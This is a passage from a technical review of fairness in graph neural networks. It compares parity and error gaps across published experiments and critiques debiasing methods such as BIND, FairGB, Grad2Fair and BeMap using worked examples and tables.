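A larger margin does not by itself mean more information, since doubling every number in the data would also double the margin. The spread has to enter the calculation too. With d neighbours and independent individual errors, it grows by a factor of √(1 + 1/d), so group separation changes by the factor

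2p / √(1 + 1/d).

The factor is 1.9 in Pokec-n, where about 96 percent of links stay within a region. It is 1.06 in Bail, the network of defendants, where Yang and colleagues' figures imply that only 54 percent of links join people of the same race. The factor is always below 2, whereas a plain average gives 3.8 for Pokec-n. In Bail, a plain average would reduce group separation to about 0.6 of its original value, if both racial groups have the same share of own-group links. So in such a mixed network, whether averaging reveals or hides a person's group depends on how much weight it gives the person's own record.

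### Predictions with and without the links

Kariotakis and Konar still cite *Say No to the Discrimination* for the claim that message passing amplifies bias. Its evidence is a comparison of four models on three networks. Each model trains on 500 labelled nodes in each Pokec network and 100 in the NBA network. One model is an MLP that also receives a description of each node's position in the network, learned with DeepWalk. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

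| | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.3 | 3.8 | 63.1 | 3.3 | 63.6 | 6.0 |
| MLP with network positions | 68.6 | 6.9 | 66.3 | 8.7 | 66.1 | 10.9 |
| GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 70.5 | 9.6 | 71.2 | 7.9 |
| Attention network (GAT) | 70.4 | 9.1 | 70.3 | 9.4 | 71.9 | 10.2 |

Both GNNs had higher accuracy and larger parity gaps than the MLP on every dataset. Some of the increase in the gaps could come from the higher accuracy, because a model that predicts field of work better will also show a larger ΔSP if fields of work differ between the two regions. Higher accuracy cannot explain the rise in ΔEO, because a perfect model has a ΔEO of zero even when labels differ between groups. From the MLP to the GCN, ΔEO rose from 2.2 to 9.1 points on Pokec-z and from 6.1 to 17.8 on NBA.

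The MLP in the second row uses each person's network position but does not average features across people. It still accounts for about half of the increase in ΔSP on Pokec-z and nearly all of it on Pokec-n. These networks are so segregated that position nearly reveals a person's region. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from using the network in any form, rather than from message passing itself.

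Jiang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training on half of the nodes and using two layers in every model. They added SGC, a GCN without nonlinear functions between its layers, along with APPNP and JKNet, which passes the output of every layer to the final prediction. They report that on Pokec-z the MLP's parity gap was 33 percent lower than GAT's, 50 percent lower than the GCN's, 59 percent lower than APPNP's and 67 percent lower than SGC's. The gaps themselves are small. Each gap below is an average over five runs, followed by its standard deviation.

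| | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP | NBA ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70.5 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 65.6 | 22.4 ± 1.9 | 18.0 ± 3.5 |
| GAT | 69.8 | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 57.8 | 20.1 ± 16.2 | 13.0 ± 13.4 |
| GCN | 71.8 | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 61.9 | 23.7 ± 2.7 | 17.5 ± 2.6 |
| SGC | 71.2 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 63.2 | 22.6 ± 3.9 | 14.3 ± 2.2 |
| APPNP | 66.9 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 63.8 | 26.5 ± 3.3 | 20.0 ± 4.6 |
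| JKNet | 66.9 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 67.9 | 27.8 ± 8.4 | 20.3 ± 7.5 |

On Pokec-z, GAT, GCN, APPNP and SGC had gaps 0.8 to 3.2 points larger than the MLP's. For GAT and GCN, the difference is within the variation between runs. It is clearest for SGC, which was slightly more accurate than the MLP, and for APPNP, which was less accurate. JKNet, which the percentages leave out, had a smaller gap than the MLP but was 3.6 points less accurate. On Pokec-n, all five GNNs had larger gaps than the MLP, at 1.9 to 3.7 points compared with 1.5.

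The pattern does not hold on NBA. The MLP, which uses no links, already has a gap of 22 points. The gap is barely larger for GCN and SGC and smaller on average for GAT, and all three have a smaller ΔEO than the MLP. GAT's result means little, because its accuracy is only 58 percent and its gap varies greatly between runs. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless write that many GNNs are less fair than the MLP on all three networks.

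The links in the NBA network carry less group and label information for averaging to use. Its sensitive homophily is 72 percent, not far above the 61 percent that random links would produce, and its label homophily is low. The network also has only 403 players. A quarter of them form the test set, and about 27 of those 100 or so players belong to the smaller nationality group, so changing the prediction for one of the 27 moves ΔSP by almost four percentage points.

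Published gaps for the same model and dataset differ more between laboratories than most of the gaps reported within a single laboratory. The MLP's parity gap on NBA is 6.0 points in *Say No to the Discrimination* and 22.4 in the table above. For a GCN on Pokec-z, the published gaps are 9.9, 8.9 (Lin and colleagues), 4.0 (Yang and colleagues) and 3.3. The amount of training data may explain some of this, since the highest figure comes from 500 labels, but Lin and Jiang both trained on half of the nodes and still reported different gaps. The direction of the effect on the Pokec networks is fairly consistent, but its size is not known to within a factor of three.

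### Separating the features from the links

An MLP can have a parity gap of 22 points, so much of the bias must already be in people's records. In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this on German, the bank dataset with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained an MLP, a GCN and a GIN, which sums over a node's neighbours instead of averaging. They trained each model both with all the features and without the four most correlated with gender, one of which is gender itself.

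With all features, the parity gap was 29.3 points for the MLP, 35.2 for the GCN and 13.6 for the GIN. Without the four features, it was 8.3, 11.4 and 3.0. Removing those features cut the MLP's gap by 21 points, whereas adding the links through a GCN widened it by only 6. Wang and colleagues conclude from the GCN that using the graph can worsen discrimination, but on this dataset their GIN's gap was less than half the MLP's, and the GIN ranked good and bad risks slightly better. On Credit, both GNNs had a larger gap than the MLP, by 1.0 point for the GCN and 2.6 for the GIN.

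Wang and colleagues also found that averaging can change which features reveal gender. One feature in the German dataset was nearly unrelated to gender before averaging and became strongly correlated with it after a few steps. This can happen because averaging gives more influence to people with many links. Suppose men and women have the same average income, but the well-connected men are rich and the well-connected women are poor. In a network where people mostly link within their gender, a typical man's neighbours are then richer than a typical woman's.

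When they chose the four features by their correlation after averaging, the GCN's gap on German fell further, from 11.4 to 8.3 points. They take this as evidence that a method has to account for averaging. But the same choice also reduced the gap of the MLP, which never averages, from 8.3 to 6.6 points, so at least part of the benefit must have another cause.

*MAPPING* (Song and Palanisamy, 2024) varies features and links separately in synthetic networks. Each person has two sensitive attributes, a major one and a minor one, and both the features and the links come in a biased and a debiased version. The model is a two-layer GNN without nonlinear functions. Besides ΔSP, the paper reports the distance correlation between the predictions and the two attributes together, which ranges from 0 to 100 percent and is 0 only if the predictions are independent of the attributes.

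| Features | Links | ΔSP, major attribute | ΔSP, minor attribute | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Debiased | 10.5 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| Biased | Debiased | 15.4 | 29.2 | 26.8 |
| Debiased | Biased | 35.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 |
| Biased | Biased | 35.8 | 11.6 | 27.5 |

Song and Palanisamy conclude that most of the bias comes from the features, with links and message passing contributing less. The last column supports this. For the major attribute, however, biased links raised the parity gap by 25 points and biased features by only 5. The links were also more segregated by the major attribute (80 percent of biased links join people who share it, against 67 percent for the minor one), so the source of the gap differs between the two attributes.

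When the features were already biased, segregating the links as well reduced the minor attribute's parity gap from 29.2 to 11.6 points and its ΔEO from 36.2 to 0.6. The model's predictions probably followed the major attribute instead. Someone who checked only the minor attribute would have seen the segregated network as an improvement. Averaging was on in all four cases, so the experiment shows how different inputs affect a GNN but not what the GNN adds to them.

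### Neighbourhoods dominated by one group

*On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also left out an MLP and compared two families of GNN. GCN, GAT and SGC mix a node's own representation with its neighbours' in one weighted average, which works best under homophily. GraphSAGE, GCN-II, FA-GCN and H2GCN keep the node's own representation more separate, so they perform better under heterophily, the tendency to link to people who are different. The paper averaged the results within each family to compare designs rather than particular models.

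Loveland and colleagues generated networks of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 links, with two classes and two groups. Each new node attaches to an existing one with a probability proportional to that node's degree, multiplied by one factor for whether their classes match and another for whether their groups match. These factors set label homophily and sensitive homophily, each at one of five levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The classes and groups are either balanced or skewed so that a node's group makes one class three times as likely. A parameter e sets the feature bias, from 0, where the features carry no information about the group, to 1, where they encode it explicitly. For each setting, they generated ten networks and trained each model three times.

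The models that keep a node's own record separate had smaller parity and equal opportunity gaps in nearly every kind of neighbourhood, and they usually predicted better. Their advantage was greatest where at least 80 percent of a person's neighbours come from one group, whether the person's own or the other. The models that assume homophily did worst where sensitive and label homophily diverge, with ΔSP and ΔEO worse by 18 and 35 percent. Neighbours there share a person's group but not their class (or the reverse), so the average is a better indicator of group than of label, as in the earlier example with four people.

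Reducing the feature bias hardly helped the models that assume homophily when sensitive homophily was high. At e = 0.25, most of their gaps were unchanged or a couple of percent smaller. The earlier arithmetic suggests that averaging restored nearly all the group separation that weakening the features had removed. Measured in units of the spread within each group, the group averages of a feature lie 2 apart at e = 1 and 0.5 apart at e = 0.25. One step of averaging over 20 neighbours, nine in ten of them from the person's own group, raises the separation of 0.5 to about 1.9.

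Loveland and colleagues argue that any unfairness in the balanced networks must come from aggregation, since neither classes nor groups are skewed. Training an MLP, which ignores neighbours, on the same features would have tested that. Small networks also produce some gap by chance. The paper describes the features as depending on the group and not on the class, which would leave a model almost nothing to learn in a balanced network, so the description probably omits some signal about the class.

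On real networks the result is less clear. On Pokec-n, models that assume homophily had an accuracy of 66 percent and a parity gap of 6 points, against 69 percent and 1 point for models that do not assume homophily. The difference was concentrated among people who shared a class with fewer than 40 percent of their neighbours. On NBA, the models that do not assume homophily were more accurate (72 against 63 percent) and had a smaller parity gap (4 against 8 points), but their ΔEO was larger (11 against 6 points). Loveland and colleagues consider the NBA network too small for firm conclusions.

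Other laboratories' results for GraphSAGE, one of the models in the second family, don't show a consistent advantage either. On Bail, Yang and colleagues measured a parity gap of 1.1 points for GraphSAGE and 6.9 for a GCN, while Lin and colleagues measured 9.0 and 8.5. Lin and colleagues found a smaller gap for GraphSAGE than for the GCN on Pokec-z and Credit, but a larger one on NBA.

### Switching off training instead

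In *Fairness dynamics in graph neural networks*, Chatterjee and Venkatesh (2026) tested neighbour averaging with and without training. They compared African-American and Caucasian defendants, using data from COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. They linked each defendant to the 5, 10 or 20 most similar ones and ran GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT with trained weights and with random ones.

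With ten neighbours, the trained GAT had a parity gap of 17.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the GAT with random weights. The trained GAT was also more accurate. It had a 0.75 chance of ranking a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender, compared with 0.59 for the random one and 0.5 for guessing. Chatterjee and Venkatesh rightly warn that the small gap is not evidence of fairness, since a model that can barely tell people apart cannot treat groups very differently. The gap between the races in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, instead shrank with training, from 16.7 points to 10.2 for a GCN.

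Linking people to more neighbours reduced the GCN's parity gap slightly, from 19.1 points with five neighbours to 17.7 with twenty, at almost the same accuracy. More averaging again goes with a smaller gap, but the study deserves little weight. It has no MLP for comparison, and its models with random weights still average over neighbours. Several of its confidence intervals also exclude their own estimates. For example, the random GAT's ranking score is 0.586, but its interval is 0.498 to 0.574.

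### Error rates that the tables leave out

These experiments mostly report accuracy for everyone together, and ΔSP and ΔEO for the groups. Those three numbers do not determine the error gap. In any one group, let r be the share of people with a positive label, a the share who receive a positive prediction, and t the share of those with a positive label whom the model finds. The model misses r(1 − t) of the group and wrongly gives a − rt a positive prediction, so the group's error rate is

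r + a − 2rt.

ΔSP compares the positive prediction rate (a) between groups and ΔEO compares the true positive rate (t), but calculating the error gap also requires the share of nodes in each group whose true label is positive (r). Researchers have this share in their data but seldom report it with their results.

The missing number could change the conclusion. If half of the people in every group have a positive label, and ΔSP and ΔEO favour the same group, the error gap is the difference between ΔSP and ΔEO. Under these illustrative assumptions, *Say No to the Discrimination* reports averages that imply error gaps of 1.6 points for the MLP and 0.8 for the GCN on Pokec-z, and 3.8 and 3.2 on Pokec-n. Message passing would have narrowed the error gap slightly on both networks while ΔSP more than doubled. On NBA, where ΔSP rose by only 1.9 points, the error gap would have grown from 0.1 to 9.9.

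## Tracing unfairness back to training nodes and groups

Comparing two whole models can measure a gap but cannot identify the training examples that cause it. Those examples affect predictions for every node through the model's shared weights.

### How a larger group sets the shared weight

Consider a linear GNN with a single weight w. Its score for node v is w·x̄ᵥ, where x̄ᵥ is the average of one feature (say, income relative to the mean) over v and its neighbours. The label yᵥ is a repayment score. If training minimises half the squared error, each step moves w against the gradient

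Σ (w x̄ᵥ − yᵥ) x̄ᵥ, with the sum running over the training nodes v.

Suppose the repayment score rises by 1 for each unit of x̄ in group A, but by only 0.2 in group B, perhaps because recorded income is a poorer guide there. If x̄² averages 1 in both groups, the gradient becomes

m_A(w − 1) + m_B(w − 0.2),

where m_A and m_B are the numbers of training nodes. Training stops when this total is zero, although neither group's part needs to be. The resulting weight is the average of 1 and 0.2, weighted by group size. In the table, "extra error" is the mean squared error above what a group's own best weight would leave.

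| Training nodes | Shared weight | Extra error, A | Extra error, B | Average if 90% of people are in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 from A, 10 from B | 0.92 | 0.006 | 0.518 | 0.058 |
| The same, with each B node counted nine times | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

With groups of unequal size, B's extra error is 81 times A's, the square of the ratio of their sizes. Counting B's nodes nine times removes the difference but nearly triples the average extra error. Imbalance does harm here because one weight has to fit two different relationships. If the two groups had the same best weight, their sizes would not matter in this way, and A's labels would help to predict B's.

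### What the links add

Message passing enters the gradient through x̄ᵥ. In *RawlsGCN*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved that the gradient of each layer's weights in a GCN is a sum over nodes, with each node's contribution multiplied by the sum of its averaging weights. With symmetric normalisation, the averaging weights summed to 2.44 for the earlier borrower with 24 contacts and 0.77 for the one with three. For the same error and typical neighbour, the first borrower changes the layer's weights about three times as much. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) had already argued that well-connected nodes influence training more, and linked this to uneven error rates.

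The result applies only partly to demographic groups. Suppose everyone in group A has 24 contacts, everyone in group B has three, and nobody links across groups. Each person's averaging weights then add up to 1, so A's extra links give it no extra influence. People gain influence by having more links than their contacts have, so a group gains influence if its members are hubs for other people, like the shopkeepers in the earlier lending example.

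Subramonian and colleagues also find that the limit on how much one training step can change a node's loss is lower when the features around that node differ from those around the training nodes. Training on the labelled majority may therefore do little to reduce error for people whose surroundings differ from the majority's, whatever their degree.

Kang and colleagues tested two corrections. The first replaces the averaging matrix with one whose rows and columns all add up to 1. The second uses this balanced matrix only to compute the gradient and keeps the original averaging for predictions, which isolates the effect of learning. On a network of Amazon photo products, the variance of the average loss across node degrees fell from 0.646 to 0.071 with the first correction and to 0.186 with the second. Across six networks, the second correction achieved roughly 30 to 80 percent of the first's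 reduction.

The gains on the photo network may be partly due to a weak baseline. The plain GCN was only 79.6 percent accurate, well below the accuracies in the NoisyGL tests on what appears to be the same network, even though 30 percent of the training labels in those tests were wrong. Dividing by each node's own degree did almost as well as the balanced matrix, with a variance of 0.076. All these comparisons are between nodes of different degrees, not between demographic groups.

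### Finding the training nodes behind a gap

One way to measure how much a training node contributes to a gap is to delete the node, retrain the model and measure the gap again. Doing this for every training node takes a lot of computation. *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes BIND, which estimates the result without retraining.

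BIND needs a finer measure than ΔSP because deleting one node rarely changes anyone's yes-or-no prediction. Its measure, Γ, is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' predicted probabilities, which is the average distance one group's probabilities would have to move to match the other's. If three people in one group have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three in the other have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, Γ is 0.2. If the second group's probabilities all rise by 0.01, Γ becomes 0.21, while ΔSP at a cutoff of 0.5 stays the same. A second version of Γ compares only people whose true label is positive. Like ΔSP and ΔEO, neither version is an error gap.

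The estimate uses an influence function, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model changes when one observation counts for less. It has four steps:

1. The loss is an average over m training nodes, so each has a weight of 1/m. Lower the weight of node i by a small amount ε. Setting ε to 1/m deletes the node.
2. Calculate how the best weights respond, which is H⁻¹(∇Lᵢ + ∇L̃ᵢ) per unit of ε. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, Lᵢ is node i's own loss, and L̃ᵢ is the difference that i's messages make to the losses of the training nodes around it.
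3. Multiply this response by the rate at which Γ changes with each weight.
4. Multiply by 1/m to estimate how much Γ changes if i disappears. (Dong and colleagues print a minus sign here, but their definitions give a plus.)

Step 2 needs both terms because deleting a node from a graph has two effects. The model no longer learns from the node's label, and the node's neighbours no longer include its record in their averages.

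The one-weight model with 90 training nodes from A and 10 from B shows the size of each effect. Suppose node i is in A, with x̄ᵢ = 2 and yᵢ = 2. Its own term in the gradient is (0.92 · 2 − 2) · 2 = −0.32. H is 1 in this model, so dropping i's loss should change w by −0.32/100 = −0.0032.

Now suppose that i's own record is 3 and that another training node j averages over four people, including i, with x̄ⱼ = 1 and yⱼ = 1. Without i, j's average falls to 1/3, and j's gradient term changes from −0.08 to −0.23. This adds 0.0015 to w, so the estimated change in w from the whole deletion is −0.0017. Retraining gives −0.0018. An estimate that ignored the messages would be almost twice the change found by retraining.

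BIND also leaves out the effect of deleting a training node on the averages of nearby test nodes. Dong and colleagues argue that this effect is small because it shrinks as the distance and the degrees along the path increase. Their bound allows a change of up to 10 percent for a direct neighbor if the average degree along the link is ten, but up to 50 percent if it is two. The approximation is therefore least safe for people with few links.

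In tests on four networks, BIND was more than 450 times faster than retraining. Its estimates correlated at above 0.9 with the actual changes in Γ, measured on sets of nodes whose neighbourhoods did not overlap. The correlation fell on every network when Dong and colleagues switched off the message term. All the models had a single averaging layer, so messages travelled only one step.

They then deleted the nodes the method identified as most harmful and retrained the GCN. The training sets held at most 500 nodes from each class, so deletion budgets of 1 and 10 percent correspond to at most 10 and 100 people. Income is a census network with race as the sensitive attribute and high or low salary as the label. The table gives averages over three runs, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

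| | All training nodes | 1% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: accuracy | 74.7 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| Income: ΔSP | 25.9 | 19.2 | 14.7 |
| Income: ΔEO | 32.3 | 26.4 | 16.2 |
| Recidivism: accuracy | 89.8 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Recidivism: ΔSP | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Recidivism: ΔEO | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Pokec-z: accuracy | 63.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Pokec-z: ΔSP | 7.3 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Pokec-z: ΔEO | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
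| Pokec-n: accuracy | 58.5 | 60.6 | 58.8 |
| Pokec-n: ΔSP | 6.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Pokec-n: ΔEO | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

On Income, deleting about ten people from the training set cut the parity gap by a quarter without reducing accuracy. On the Pokec networks, the small budget changed ΔSP by no more than the variation between runs, but the large budget clearly reduced ΔSP. On Recidivism, neither budget had much effect.

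The main results include no run that deletes the same number of random nodes, so they don't show how much of the gains comes from choosing the right nodes and how much from training on fewer nodes. The paper also defines Γ on the test nodes, and the version for equal opportunity uses their true labels. If the deletion experiment followed that definition, the nodes to delete were chosen using data from the same people used to measure the gaps in the table, and the gains on new people would probably be smaller.

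Conversely, researchers reported at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 that adding a few nodes to a graph can worsen a GNN's fairness.

### Rebalancing whole groups

BIND traces unfairness to individual training nodes, while *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the sizes of the groups. The paper defines a group by label and sensitive attribute together, so a binary label and a binary attribute give four groups, such as women who are good credit risks. It argues that larger groups contribute more to the parameter updates and the model fits them better.

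The paper that introduces FairGB first tests two standard remedies on GraphSAGE, with no other change to the model. Reweighting multiplies each training node's loss by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its group. Oversampling duplicates nodes from the smaller groups, together with their links, until all groups are the same size. The paper compares both remedies with four dedicated fairness methods. CAF, which compares each node with similar ones from another group or class, had the best average rank of the four.

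| | GraphSAGE | CAF | Reweighting | Oversampling | FairGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: accuracy | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| German: ΔSP | 28.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Bail: accuracy | 88.6 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 | 92.6 |
| Bail: ΔSP | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Credit: accuracy | 75.8 | 75.4 | 75.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |
| Credit: ΔSP | 15.9 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Both simple remedies had a smaller parity gap than CAF on all three networks. But a model can also shrink this gap by approving nearly everyone, a problem Ye and colleagues found in other fairness methods. The share of people a model approves can be calculated from its accuracy, its F1 score (which combines precision with the share of positives found) and the share of positive labels. In the German dataset, where 70 percent of clients are good risks, the published averages give approval rates of about 79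 percent for GraphSAGE, 90 percent for reweighting and 98 percent for FairGB.

The other two networks provide better evidence. If 78 percent of the test labels in Credit are positive, as in the whole dataset, GraphSAGE and the reweighted model both approve a little over 70 percent of people. Yet reweighting cuts the gap from 15.9 to 4.6 points. Under the same assumption, FairGB approves about 87 percent, so part of its further gain may come from approving more people. On Bail, FairGB improves accuracy by four points and reduces a gap that was already small.

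Simple rebalancing, which repeats or upweights a few nodes, encourages the model to memorise them, and each repeated node needs links that nobody has observed. FairGB therefore combines two modules.

The first, counterfactual node mixup, creates new training nodes by blending each training node with a partner that has either the same label and a different sensitive attribute, or a different label and the same sensitive attribute. If the blend is 70 percent one node and 30 percent the other, the method mixes their features and labels in those proportions and draws the new node's links from their neighbours in the same way.

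Li, Dong and colleagues support this with a theorem that balanced groups make the sensitive attribute statistically independent of the label. The theorem nearly restates what balance means, and it concerns the training data, not the model's predictions.

The second module, the contribution alignment loss, balances how strongly the groups affect training. It adds up the size of the loss gradient over each group's nodes and weights each group in inverse proportion to its total. If four groups have totals of 60, 20, 15 and 5, their weights are 1.7, 5, 6.7 and 20, so each contributes 100. The module takes the gradient at the model's output, so for a given node it depends only on the prediction error, w x̄ᵥ − yᵥ, which is the first factor in the earlier formula. It leaves out the second factor, the averaged features, so groups with equal totals can still change the model's weights by different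 amounts.

To test the modules separately, Li, Dong and colleagues removed one at a time. The table gives ΔSP.

| | GraphSAGE | Mixup only | Weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28.2 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Bail | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Credit | 15.9 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Weighting and mixup each remove most of the gap when used alone, and weighting does slightly better. The figure of 3.3 for the full method on Credit conflicts with the 1.6 in the main comparison. On Bail, which has only 100 labelled nodes, mixup alone was more accurate than weighting alone (94.0 percent against 87.2). Weighting alone was more accurate on Credit, which has 4,000 labelled nodes (78.2 percent against 74.5). Li, Dong and colleagues suggest that mixup's blended nodes prevent memorisation when labels are scarce.

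In a plot of the representations learned on Bail, the two racial groups overlap under GraphSAGE and are easier to tell apart under FairGB, even though FairGB has a smaller parity gap. Li, Dong and colleagues explain that in FairGB the boundary between the labels is perpendicular to the boundary between the races. A model can therefore separate groups clearly without using that separation to make its decisions.

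### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Reweighting by group requires the sensitive attribute, which privacy law may prevent a lender from collecting. *Grad2Fair* uses gradients as a substitute. Across seven synthetic networks with increasing bias, the difference between the groups' average gradients on misclassified training nodes had a correlation of 0.93 with the parity gap. Among real networks, the two groups' gradients barely overlapped in German but overlapped completely in Pokec-z.

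The method first makes a model more biased by training it normally for a short period, then only on the half of the training nodes about which it is most confident. Next, it finds the training nodes that this model misclassifies and measures how sensitive each one's loss is to the node's own features. Finally, it trains a new model on all training nodes, giving extra weight to the misclassified nodes whose loss is most sensitive.

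Theorem 1 concerns the first stage. It divides the training nodes into a majority that fits the model's shortcuts and a minority that does not, and states that training on confident nodes widens the difference in loss between them. Assumption 1 is that almost all confident nodes belong to the majority. The proof also assumes that each step helps the majority more than the minority. One step with learning rate η then widens the difference by at least

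η(α − β)‖g‖² − Lη²‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient on the confident nodes, α and β measure how closely the majority's and minority's gradients align with it, and L limits how fast gradients change. The result is positive if η is below (α − β)/L.

Because α > β is an assumption, the theorem adds little beyond the condition on the learning rate. It also does not prove that the minority in this sense is a demographic one. In a one-layer GCN, a node's response to its own features is its error times w/n, where n is its degree plus one. For the same error, a person with one contact has a response five times as large as a person with nine. The extra weight may therefore go to poorly connected people, whichever group they belong to.

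The experiments provide little evidence that the first stage helps. Removing it made the predictions fairer in most cases, and the published results for Credit and Pokec-n were produced without it. Removing the second stage brought the gaps back to about the level of an ordinary model.

In the full comparison, the method reduced a GCN's ΔSP on Credit from 11.9 to 4.7 points and its ΔEO from 9.4 to 3.6, while accuracy rose from 73.8 to 75.0 percent. The new ΔSP had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over five runs, so the benefit varied greatly between runs. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points, and accuracy fell from 68.6 to 67.2 percent. The method adds almost no computation to each training pass.

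### Imbalance or message passing

Unequal groups in the training data may matter more than message passing, since simple reweighting removed most of the parity gap on all three of its test networks without changing the averaging. Unequal groups affect an MLP too, which would help explain why MLPs in the earlier experiments already had large gaps on German.

However, a remedy can work without identifying the cause of the unfairness. In the one-weight example, counting B's nodes nine times would also offset a disadvantage that came from B's neighbourhoods. The three networks are also a poor test of message passing because their links come from similarity between records. Li, Dong and colleagues did not test the Pokec networks, whose links are friendships.

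The two explanations also overlap, because group sizes determine how many terms each group has in the gradient and message passing determines the averaged features in every term. BIND's estimates became less accurate without the message term, and Kang and colleagues' gradient correction usually left much of the degree bias.

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña et al., 2026) describes a mechanism that balanced training data would not remove. It treats message passing as heat spreading through a network. Differences between node values fade quickly within well-connected parts of the graph and slowly between parts with few links. If those parts coincide with the sensitive groups, the difference between the groups lasts longest. In the extreme case of two groups with no links between them, repeated averaging leaves every member of a group with the same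 value, whatever weights the loss assigns. Practical GNNs have too few layers to reach that point.

A direct test would be to train an MLP and a GNN on the same segregated network, each with and without group weights, and report error rates for each group. If the weights closed the gap equally well in both, imbalance would be the better explanation. If a gap remained only in the GNN, it would have to come from the links.

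## Experiments that change which neighbours count

Group weights change how much each group contributes to training, but not how the network averages neighbours. Other researchers have changed the averaging instead. Some remove or weaken links, some add information about the other group, and some build a fairness condition into every averaging step. If a gap shrinks when only the averaging changes, the averaging must affect it.

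That does not prove that averaging created the gap, because a well-mixed average also hides group differences that were already in people's own records. In the earlier example, the error gap was 15.2 points without averaging and 6.4 points in the mixed network. The MLP baseline is therefore a useful comparison. A fix that brings a GNN's gap down to the MLP's level has undone what the links added, and one that brings it lower has also removed bias that came from the features.

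### Balancing one neighbourhood

The simplest fix is to average over equal numbers of people from each group. In the segregated example, a member of group A has nine contacts, eight from A and one from B. Because there is only one record from B, a balanced sample can include only one from A, which is the person's own. The average therefore leaves out all eight contacts from A.

The next table applies this rule to everyone in both example networks. As before, they would all repay, the records of B's members have an average error of 0.4, and the lender refuses anyone with a score above 0.5.

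| | Segregated, all contacts | Segregated, balanced | Mixed, all contacts | Mixed, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records averaged | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Average error, group A | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average error, group B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Spread | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Wrongly refused, group A | 7.3% | 33.6% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| Wrongly refused, group B | 32.9% | 33.6% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
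| Error gap | 25.6 points | 0 | 6.4 points | 0 |

Balancing closes the gap in both networks. In the segregated network, it does so almost entirely by making predictions worse for A. B gains nothing there, because the lower average error does not make up for the extra noise. In the mixed network, A loses about six points and B gains slightly. Balancing therefore does the least harm where the neighbourhoods were already fairly balanced.

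Balancing the groups causes more errors when contacts in the other group tend to have a different label. Suppose repayers have a score of 0.1 and defaulters 0.9, and a repayer in A has eight contacts in A who repay and one in B who defaults. The average over all ten people, including the repayer, is 0.18. Giving each group equal weight raises it to 0.5, so a lender with a cutoff of 0.45 would refuse a reliable borrower because of one contact.

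For someone with no contacts in the other group, no sample of contacts can be balanced.

### BeMap

BeMap, the method from Lin and colleagues, applies this idea to all nodes and draws new samples in every training pass:

1. Before training, count how many members of each group lie within L links of each node, where L is the number of layers. The node's balance score is 1/(|difference between the two counts| + 1).
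2. In each pass, sample from every node's contacts, choosing each contact with a probability proportional to that contact's balance score.
3. If the node and its contacts include both groups, keep equal numbers from each, counting the node itself.
4. If they all belong to one group, keep four contacts or a quarter of them, whichever is more.
5. Run ordinary message passing on the sampled links and update the weights.

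The balance score helps people who have no contacts in the other group. A contact with 12 members of one group and 10 of the other within two links has a score of 1/3, while a contact with 40 and 2 has a score of 1/39, so the sampling favours the first contact thirteen to one. With two layers, the first contact passes on information from records in the other group that the person has no direct link to.

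Many users have no contacts in the other region. The version of Pokec-z that Lin and colleagues used has only 5,631 users, with an average of 6.4 contacts each. If 95 percent of those links stay within a region, as in the full network, the average user has 0.32 contacts in the other region. Even if these links were scattered at random, about 73 percent of users would have none. For most users, then, BeMap cannot balance the direct contacts and can only select a subset of them to keep.

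The parity gap on Pokec-z fell from 8.86 points for a GCN to 0.74, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 7.81 to 1.55. Accuracy fell from 70.6 to 68.9 percent. The chance that the model ranks a random positive user above a random negative one fell further, from 76.4 to 72.3 percent.

The effect did not carry over to Pokec-n, which has the same kind of links and labels. The parity gap there fell only from 6.8 to 5.6 points, well within the variation between runs, and accuracy stayed at 68.4 percent. The method cut the GCN's parity gap by 66 percent on the bail network and 41 percent on the credit network.

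Lin and colleagues tested how much the balance scores contribute by comparing them with uniform sampling, which gives every neighbour the same probability, and degree-based sampling, which favours neighbours with many links. The versions in this table use square-root weights, so the figures for BeMap differ slightly from those above.

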